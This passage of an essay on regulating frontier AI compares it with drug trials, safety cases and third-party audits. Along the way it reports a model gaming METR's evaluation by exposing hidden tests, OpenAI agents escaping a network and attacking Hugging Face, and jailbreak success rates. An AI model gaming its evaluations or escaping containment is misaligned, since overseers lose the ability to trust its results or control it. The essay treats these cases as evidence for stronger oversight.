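The regulator has to know roughly what c and v are, and must announce its standard before the trial and stick to it. If it underestimates v by a factor of ten, its limit is ten times too loose. The trial also has to be honest, because a sponsor that can bias the design or publish only the successes has a higher chance of passing than the regulator thinks. Risk aversion matters less, since Bates and colleagues show that risk-averse companies are even easier to deter, though some with good products will stay away too.

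The most troublesome assumption for AI is that the company knows how good its product is. Tetenov extends his result to companies that are unsure, but only if their earnings don't rise at an increasing rate with the quality of the product. In his counterexample, a company thinks there is a 90% chance that its product is harmful and would earn nothing if approved, and a 10% chance that it is excellent and would earn 10. An approved product with no effect would earn 1 and the trial costs 0.5, so the regulator sets the limit at 50%. At that limit, a harmful product passes 16% of the time and an excellent one 84%. The company expects to gain 0.1 × 0.84 × 10 − 0.5 = 0.34, so it runs the trial. But if an excellent product does society as much good as a harmful one does damage, the expected effect on society is negative, because 0.9 × 0.16 is more than 0.1 × 0.84.

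This looks uncomfortably like the position of frontier developers. Their best model may earn far more than their decent ones, and they often can't tell what a new model will do before testing it.

The ratio c/v also leaves out how much damage a bad product would do. That doesn't matter as long as nobody submits a bad product. But if a developer submits a dangerous model without realising it, a 0.1% chance of approving a model that would do $1 trillion of damage is an expected loss of $1 billion. For frontier models, c/v is therefore the loosest standard a regulator should consider, and the potential damage may call for a much tighter one.

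### Cheap retries

The limit of c/v still holds if a company runs many trials and submits the best, as long as each trial costs the full c. Tetenov's reasoning is that if one attempt loses money on average, twenty attempts at the same price lose twenty times as much.

Retries become a problem when they are cheap. Suppose the first trial costs $50 million, approval is worth $1 billion and the regulator accepts a 5% chance that a useless product passes a trial. If each further attempt costs only $1 million, a company with a useless product can keep going until it passes. On average this takes 20 attempts and costs $50 million + 19 × $1 million = $69 million, far less than the $1 billion that approval is worth. To deter the company, the regulator has to make even a $1 million attempt lose money on average, which means lowering the accepted chance from 5% to about 0.1%.

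The same reasoning applies to a company that measures many outcomes in a single trial and needs only one to come out well. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, find that the less extra tests add to the cost, the more the regulator should tighten its standard. If twenty tests cost no more than one, the limit on each test's false positive rate should be about a twentieth as high. If they cost twenty times as much, the limit doesn't need to change.

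Retrying a failed test costs far less for software than for drugs. A developer whose model fails a safety test can adjust it and try again, perhaps the next day. Sometimes the adjustment only trains the model to pass that test, without fixing the problem. A regulator could require developers to report every attempt, switch to unseen questions after each failure, or make a failed applicant pay for a full new round of tests.

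A regulator could also approve a product in steps. Bates and colleagues imagine a licence that caps a company's profit, with a higher cap for stronger evidence. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends this to a company that keeps collecting data and stops whenever it likes. The paper's score for evidence behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, at fair odds, against the claim that the product is useless. If the product is useless, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20 and at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching $1,000, however long the game goes on.

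If entry costs $50 million, the regulator could allow $500 million of profit once the score reaches 20 and a further $25 billion once it reaches 1,000. A useless product would earn at most 500/20 + 25,000/1,000 = $50 million on average, which only covers the cost of entry. The company can look at its data every day without gaining an unfair advantage.

This would fit frontier models well in one respect, since developers often release them to a few customers first. But a dangerous agent could cause its worst harm during that limited release, even if the developer's profit were capped.

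### What a clean record proves

A developer that doesn't know whether its model is dangerous can test it many times and count the failures. If the model fails each trial with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The boundary is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

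When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A trial in which 3,000 patients take a new pill and none suffers liver failure shows only that the rate is probably below one in 1,000. It cannot rule out the liver failure rate of one in 10,000 described earlier. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

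Testers could put three million questions to a chatbot, though a drug trial could never enroll that many patients. Running that many tests would be expensive for agents that work on each task for days. But the rule only holds for trials that are independent of each other and representative of real use. Attackers don't pick their questions at random. They look for one that works, and once somebody finds it, thousands of others can copy it. Trials also aren't independent when agents influence each other, so the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged messages before the attack on Hugging Face were much closer to one trial than to 1,200.

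A regulator also has to decide what failure rate is low enough. If people use a model a billion times a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures every day. That may be acceptable if the failures are wrong recipes, but not if they are useful help with a biological weapon.

### Harms without known probabilities

Nobody can run even one trial of a catastrophe, let alone three million. Carpenter and Ezell think the comparison with drugs is weakest here. FDA reviewers know most of what can go wrong with a pill. For example, they can measure liver damage, have decades of data on how often drugs cause it, and know what happens to patients afterwards. The harms they worry about are also usually common enough for a trial of realistic size to provide evidence about them.

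Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet put probabilities on the main dangers of frontier AI. The economist Frank Knight distinguished this kind of uncertainty from ordinary risk in 1921. Under such uncertainty, people can list the possible events but can't say how likely they are. With AI, people may not even be able to complete the list. Testers tend to look for harms that somebody has already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell point out that banks went through stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but those tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

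If they are right, and I think they largely are, a law requiring developers to prove that the yearly chance of catastrophe is below one in a million would mostly produce made-up numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) likewise reports that rapid technical change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus.

The objection doesn't settle what a regulator should do about a particular model, though. When nobody knows the probability, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the developer does, the model stays off the market, and if the regulator does, it goes on sale. Carpenter and Ezell warn against taking the developer's burden to extremes. They don't think the harshest response is justified just because someone can imagine a model leading to the end of the world, since that is true of almost any new model. They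 want regulators to consider both the disaster and how people would probably react as it unfolded.

Despite the objection, testers can also measure the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. They can observe how often AI agents break out of a sealed test network, and how often the company's monitors notice, even though they can't observe how often agents destroy a power grid.

### Safety cases

A safety case assembles such measurements into an argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The operator makes a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and supplies evidence for each. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

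For example, Larch's developer might claim that it can safely run 1,000 copies of Larch as programmers inside the company. It might support this by claiming that fewer than 1% of attempts to break out of the closed network would succeed, and that the monitors would miss fewer than 1% of successful escapes. By the rule of three, 300 varied break-out attempts without a success would support the first claim, and 300 staged escapes without a miss would support the second. Multiplying the two rates gives an undetected escape in fewer than one attempt in 10,000, which would take 30,000 trials to show directly.

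The saving holds only if the two protections fail independently. One wrong network setting could both let an agent out and disconnect the monitor meant to catch it. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models used a misconfiguration to get limited internet access, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

Dangerous industries have long used safety cases. British nuclear operators have to produce them as a condition of their site licences. The offshore oil industry adopted them after an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in 1988 and killed 167 people. The public inquiry concluded that operators should have to show how they control their major hazards. Since regulations passed in 1992, companies have not been allowed to operate a platform in British waters until the regulator has accepted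 its safety case. The British offshore regime is therefore a form of approval regulation, but the operator chooses much of the evidence.

That freedom is useful when technology changes too fast for a fixed list of tests, but it is also how safety cases go wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been finished not long before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible for it had assumed the aircraft must be safe after some 30 years of service, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. They missed a design flaw that could bring leaking fuel into contact with a very hot pipe. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has argued that the format encourages such mistakes, because people who set out to show that a system is safe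 tend to look for evidence that it is.

OpenAI took up the idea after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The company said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and software strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.) Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because models develop unexpected complexity as they become more capable.

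The timing is a reason for caution. OpenAI halted this kind of training after the September escape and resumed it on 1 October, three days after publishing the statement. By then it had tightened security and cut off internet access for frontier training. But Singh reports that three weeks later, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

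By 18 November, OpenAI was saying in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. It names its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as possible reviewers. It has also given four outside organisations access to parts of its work. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine claims about, for example, whether training gave models any incentive to subvert their developers, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Such claims are specific enough for an outsider to refute, unlike most public assurances about AI safety.

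Safety cases therefore partly answer Carpenter and Ezell. With a safety case, a regulator can judge a model without estimating the probability of catastrophe, and the developer has to write down assumptions that others can challenge. Safety cases don't help with dangers that nobody has thought to include.

Safety cases are also vulnerable to the profit incentive. A developer that stands to make billions of dollars from approval can rewrite a rejected argument for very little, and few other ways of trying again are as cheap. A regulator that relies on safety cases should agree with the developer in advance on what result would defeat each claim, keep every rejected draft on file, and require new evidence, not just new wording, before it reviews the case again.

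## Running trials that the sponsor cannot steer

Sponsors have found many ways to bias a trial or hide its results, and over several decades regulators, journals and researchers have developed nine safeguards in response. Each is easiest to understand alongside the trick it prevents, so suppose the maker of the blood-pressure pill knows the pill is useless but wants a good result.

### The tricks and their remedies

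A company could run five trials and report only the best. Pre-registration makes this harder, because a company that publishes each trial's plan and endpoint before it has any results can't easily hide a trial later.

The company could also give everybody the pill and announce that their blood pressure fell. People tend to join such trials when their readings are unusually high, and many of those readings would have fallen without the pill. A control group shows how many would have. The company can still cheat by comparing its pill with a weak alternative, such as an older drug at too low a dose. *Negative pressure wound therapy*, a study of missing trial results for a wound treatment, lists inappropriate comparisons among the practices that researchers have linked to industry funding.

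Randomisation stops the company's doctors from steering healthier patients towards the pill. Blinding keeps staff and patients from knowing who is taking it, so a nurse who hopes the pill works can't record a reading of 141 as 139 only for the patients taking it.

If the company measured fifty unrelated outcomes, the chance of at least one passing a 5% test by luck would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Fixing the endpoint in advance stops the company from choosing whichever outcome passed, provided somebody checks the published article against the plan. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* looked at 105 antidepressant trials, of which the FDA considered 52 negative or questionable. Ten of those 52 appeared positive when published because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one.

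A company that can see how each group is doing halfway through can adjust the trial or keep quiet about deaths. Large trials therefore have an independent data monitoring committee, which sees the results by group while the sponsor doesn't. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that the FDA had approved because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, which doctors assumed would save lives after a heart attack. In 1989 its monitoring board recommended stopping two of the drugs early because too many patients on them were dying. By the final count, 63 of 755 patients taking those drugs had died, against 26 of 743 taking a placebo. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, so a trial with that as its endpoint would have succeeded.

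The next safeguard is to test the drug on more people in each phase, which protects against haste more than deceit. If a drug has a common and serious side effect, starting with a few dozen volunteers limits the harm to a few people instead of hundreds.

Stopping rules specify in advance when a trial may end early. Without them, the company could keep checking the results and stop when they happened to look good. With five evenly spaced checks, each at the usual 5% cut-off, a useless drug has about a 14% chance of passing.

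Finally, full publication means the company must report every trial's results, including the bad ones. Otherwise doctors would choose between drugs using only the results that sellers wanted to publish.

### Do the safeguards work?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides the best-known evidence for pre-registration. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been on the public register before publication, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards had been registered before publication, and only two (8%) found a benefit.

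Kaplan and Irvin checked whether the later trials had set a harder test by comparing new drugs with effective old ones, but about the same share used a placebo in both periods. They also found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. If the investigators had been able to choose their main outcome afterwards, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials could have claimed success, which is close to the earlier trials' success rate.

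Registration probably doesn't explain all of the change. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, when the register opened, so many of them must have been registered partway through. Standards for reporting results improved in the same years, and companies may have been developing fewer good heart drugs. The 8% also looks low beside other evidence. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

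The evidence for full publication is stronger, because the FDA has records of trials that never reached a journal. Companies must register with the agency every trial they intend to use for approval. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues used those records to study 74 trials of 12 drugs. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that suggested success, and three were published in line with the FDA's view. A doctor who relied on the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%. The published articles also made the drugs look 32% more effective overall than the FDA's data did. Turner's team couldn't tell whether companies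 had held results back or journals had turned them down.

Some failed trials are published in a form that few readers would recognise. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* describes articles that combine several trials, often to answer a different question from the one the trials were designed to answer. One trial of the antidepressant duloxetine appeared in 44 such articles and another in 36. Only 5% of all the pooled articles had a negative conclusion.

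Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 unsuccessful trials, or 47%, up from 11% for the older drugs. The researchers think rules on registering trials and reporting results, including a 2007 law, probably played a major part in the improvement. But more than half of the unsuccessful trials were still missing or disguised, and weak enforcement of the 2007 law had left more than $5 billion in fines uncollected.

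Even a registered and blinded trial can favour whoever paid for it. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing company-funded studies with others. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Yet they did no worse on the standard checks for bias and did better on blinding.

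Part of that gap may be innocent, since companies prefer to pay for trials of products that look likely to work. But a company can also influence the result before any of the standard checks apply. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the ways reviewers say a sponsor can influence a study, starting with how it frames the question. A pill that its maker tests only against a placebo can beat the placebo in every trial and still be worse than the pill patients already take. A regulator therefore needs a say in the question as well as the method.

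Running trials that the sponsor cannot steer will be harder for frontier models, because nobody has agreed on which questions the trials should answer. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

Developers mostly test models for dangerous knowledge with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. Leading models beat human experts on several biology benchmarks. But a benchmark score is a stand-in for what people fear, just as irregular heartbeats were a stand-in for deaths. An uplift trial directly measures how much an AI model helps people do a task, by randomly giving some of them access to it and comparing the two groups' results.

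*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind to date. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and paid them to work in a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. After giving everyone four hours of training in using AI models, they randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

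The participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and they had to pick the right supplies from a list that included useless ones. The endpoint was completing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

By drug-trial standards, this was a careful design. The researchers registered the trial before it started and had an independent statistician randomly assign the participants. Participants knew whether they had AI, but two couriers collected the samples and mixed them so that the assessors couldn't tell which group they came from. The researchers did change two of the trial's rules after it began. On the second day, they made it easier to move on from the opening task because few people were passing. After the trial, they cut the amount of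 virus needed for success to a fifth of the original figure. They made both changes before they knew who was in which group, which makes the changes less suspicious.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was an estimated 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore reasonably consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

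The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. About 69% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the other group, and it was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all five tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

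The researchers had chosen the endpoint in advance, so the main result is that they found no significant difference. Without a fixed endpoint, a developer could have announced that people did slightly worse with AI, or a campaigner could have left out everyone with poor attendance and announced a significant improvement in growing cells (80% against 63%).

This result is much weaker than it sounds. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the tasks turned out to be far harder. To detect an effect four times in five with the usual two-sided 5% cut-off, a trial needs a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the cut-off plus 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection). With 76 people in each group and a base rate of 6.6%, that takes a success rate of about 22% with AI:

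(0.22 − 0.066) / √[(0.22 × 0.78 + 0.066 × 0.934) / 76] ≈ 2.8

The exact one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used gives almost the same result. So AI would have had to more than triple the success rate before the trial could be expected to detect the effect. The researchers' own calculation is slightly more favourable, but still gives only a 36% chance of detecting a rise to about 12%. The trial would probably have missed a near doubling in the number of novices who can make a virus, even though such an increase would alarm most biosecurity experts.

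### Why the result doesn't carry over to current models

The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026. On this timetable, many customers have already stopped using the tested models by the time the results are published.

The 2025 models also held up the AI group's DNA assembly, because they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Later models could plausibly help with this. Hong and colleagues point to newer biology software that makes far fewer such errors, and they warn against treating their result as a worst case. People are also getting more practice with AI. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

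When a job has several steps, small improvements in each can greatly raise the share of people who finish it. Suppose a job has three steps, and people succeed at each 40% of the time, independently of the others. Then 0.4³, or 6.4%, of people finish. If a better model raises the success rate for each step to 60%, 0.6³, or 21.6%, finish. The share who finish could therefore stay the same with one generation of models and more than triple with the next.

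### When the sponsor wants to find nothing

Most drug trials are designed to find a difference, but a developer that tests whether its model helps people make a virus hopes to find none. A regulator therefore has to guard against design choices that make "no significant difference" more likely, such as too few participants, a very hard task or a short deadline. Pre-registration doesn't prevent these choices, because the developer can simply register them in advance.

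Drug regulators already have a method for claims of this kind, which they use when a company says its new drug is no worse than an old one. Before the trial, the company must name the largest acceptable difference. It must then show that the true difference is probably smaller. If an AI regulator set that limit at a doubling of novices' success rate, a developer that submitted Hong and colleagues' results would fail, because their confidence interval goes up to 2.62.

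Even if the model made no difference, passing such a test at a base rate of 6.6% would take about 460 people in each group, six times the size of the 2025 trial. With an easier task that a third of the people without AI could complete, about 65 in each group would be enough.

A regulator could also ask for a third group that gets help known to work. Several of the newer antidepressant trials that Turner and colleagues studied included patients on an established drug. If that drug also fails to beat the placebo, the trial probably couldn't have detected an effect. In an uplift trial, the third group could consult an experienced biologist. If that group did no better than people with only the internet, the developer couldn't use the trial to claim that its model was harmless.

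### Three readings of one model

Most AI testing involves no human participants. Testers give a model tasks and score its answers, which is quick and cheap, but the score may not have a clear meaning. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the number of hours a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time.

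GPT-5.6 Sol kept cheating. In one task it hid code in its early submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to score it, and in another it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The result then depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
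|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR had a standard rule, the equivalent of a fixed endpoint, which prevents anyone from picking the most convenient number. But following the rule doesn't make 11.3 hours a good measurement, because a model that cheats on a task may or may not have been able to do it honestly. The tests also contain very few long tasks, with only five of the 228 taking 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

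METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from the general trend and from other scores OpenAI had supplied that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. If a law required approval for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under one figure and need approval under the other two. A regulator should then treat the test as failed and ask for a new one with the loopholes closed.

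Publication was also less protected than it would be for a drug trial. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. The blinding was also incomplete, because models can behave differently when they detect a test.

### Staged release as a substitute for phases

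Developers have begun to release their most dangerous models in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model Claude Mythos Preview from the public and restricted it to a consortium of technology companies called Project Glasswing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that about 40 organisations had access at that point. Their task was to find and fix security flaws before attackers could exploit them. Companies critical to the internet and maintainers of widely shared software had priority, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

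9to5Mac (2026) reported that Anthropic expanded the project in June to around 200 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists two successors, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, which were also available only to vetted organisations at first.

Drug trials move towards the people who will eventually take the drug. Anthropic's expansion from 40 users to 200 resembles the move from phase 1 to phase 2, but Anthropic started with security teams it trusted, who are among the people least likely to misuse the model. This gives defenders a head start, a benefit that drug phases don't offer. The teams' experience can also reveal accidents and show how useful the model is, but it provides very little evidence of what criminals would do with the same access.

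The sample is also small. If all 200 organisations used the model without a serious incident, a regulator using the rule of three could only rule out incident rates above about 1.5% per organisation. One organisation can run thousands of copies, so the regulator should limit the number of copies and what they can access, as well as the number of customers.

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6 Astra and staged the release by feature. The company said in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that the model could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It planned to release Astra anyway but to keep the strongest cyber features for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Those features would then go to members of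 OpenAI's programme for defenders. The safety of giving everyone else the model depends on how reliably it refuses harmful requests.

The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests where people or programs tried to get around its safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. That is a big improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. OpenAI would need to spot and block attackers quickly.

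A regulator could make either approach more like real phases by requiring the developer to name an endpoint for each stage, give an outside committee access to the usage logs, and agree in advance on what would halt the expansion, such as a customer's agent breaking into an outside system. The committee would need to be able to detect such a break-in promptly. After the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI took another week to find that its own agents were probably responsible.

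## Choosing who tests and who pays

METR needed OpenAI's permission both to test GPT-5.6 Sol and to publish its report. A regulator needs an arrangement that would still work if the tester were less scrupulous or the result could cost the developer billions.

There are four basic options. The company can test its own product or hire an outsider, as companies hire accountants to check their books. A public authority can choose the outsider instead, or do the testing itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) describes much the same four types of auditor, drawing on nine auditing regimes in fields such as aviation, medical software and accounting. The table largely follows its comparison.

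| Who tests | Cost | Expertise | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Low, since it already has the staff and equipment | Knows the product best | Complete | Very little, because the tester's employer profits from a pass |
| An outsider the company hires | A market price, which competition can push below the cost of proper work | Specialists, available quickly | Whatever the contract allows | Weak, because lenient testers get hired again |
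| An outsider an authority assigns | A fee the authority sets, plus the time it takes to appoint someone | The same specialists | Depends on legal powers and security clearance | Better, unless the tester has other business with the company |
| The authority | A public budget or an industry levy, and slow hiring | The authority has to build it up | Strong if the law gives a right of entry | Strongest on paper, though politicians can interfere |

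Companies will always do some of the testing, since nobody else knows the product as well. Deciding who checks their work is harder, but an experiment on factories in India provides unusually good evidence on that question.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat required yearly audits of the most polluting factories. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, sampled its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator. To limit conflicts of interest, the court barred audit firms from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

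Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Some auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of a different system, run with the regulator's help. The two-year experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 factories to follow new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

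Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and each factory had to accept its assigned auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

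Re-checking one reading in five is a stronger deterrent than it sounds. If an auditor invents ten readings and each has an independent 20% chance of a re-check, the chance that none is re-checked is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also re-checked a sample of factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The results were especially bad for particles in boiler smoke, where auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit but the re-checks found 59% above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. The auditors were evidently choosing passing numbers close enough to the limit to look believable.

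Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 80%, to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors. Some cheating continued under the new rules, with 39% of the auditors' particle readings falling just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

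About six months after the last audits, the researchers also measured pollution at both groups of factories and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose.

Those results fit how the regulator punished violations. Factories emitting more than ten times the limit faced closure notices or power disconnection in over 70% of cases, while those less than 50% above the limit faced them in under 10%. The dirtiest factories had the most to fear from an honest report, and they were the ones that cut emissions. Honest auditing would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had never shut any factories down.

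The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. A few very dirty factories under the old rules account for much of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every factory under the new rules got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but there was no comparison group without it in the second year.

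Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If factories can still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and if nobody repeats the readings, auditors can take a higher fee and still invent the numbers. They also caution that two years is a short time, and that the people doing the re-checks could eventually collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300.

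Gujarat adopted the reform across the state in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the regulator nor the auditors can influence the choice, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie, the non-profit that supported the study, reports that the new scheme also kept the fixed fee and the re-checks. 3ie thinks local politics contributed a lot to the reform, because factories, auditors and officials already agreed that the old system didn't work.

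### What an AI regulator could copy

Random assignment and central payment would be quite easy to apply to frontier models. Re-checks would be harder, because two honest teams sampling the same chimney should get similar readings, but two teams testing GPT-5.6 Sol could get very different results just by treating its cheating differently. To re-check an AI audit, a second team would need the same version of the model, the same tools and the first team's complete logs. It could then repeat a random sample of the tests and look for behaviour that the first team left out.

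An accuracy bonus would also have less effect on AI auditors. In Gujarat, the gap between the best and worst pay was 17,500 rupees, or about $350, which was apparently enough to make a difference. No accuracy bonus could match what a frontier developer stands to gain from a favourable report. An AI regulator would have to rely more on re-checks and the threat of barring dishonest auditors.

Rotating evaluators frequently could also waste effort, because each new one may need months to learn how a developer's systems fit together. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about financial auditors and suggest assigning them for longer than a year.

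### How Boeing certified the 737 MAX

Stein and colleagues found that public bodies are heavily involved in every stage of aviation audits, from writing the rules to judging the evidence. Private companies can still do much of the work within a public system, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised a unit of about 1,500 Boeing employees to check compliance on its behalf, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw the unit.

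The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, even on a reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing's unit.

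Investigators for a US House committee later found that in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but nobody told the agency.

Boeing had a strong commercial reason to avoid extra pilot training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each MAX if its pilots had to train in a simulator. In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a "new function" might mean more certification work and more training. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. When Boeing surveyed its FAA representatives in 2016, 39% of those who replied said they had perceived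 undue pressure.

Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total, and the FAA then grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing's representatives had the expertise and access an auditor needs, but their careers depended on the company whose aircraft they were checking.

### The breast implants that passed every inspection

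Under European law, private organisations called notified bodies certify riskier medical devices. The manufacturer chooses one and pays it. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, used the German firm TÜV Rheinland from 1997.

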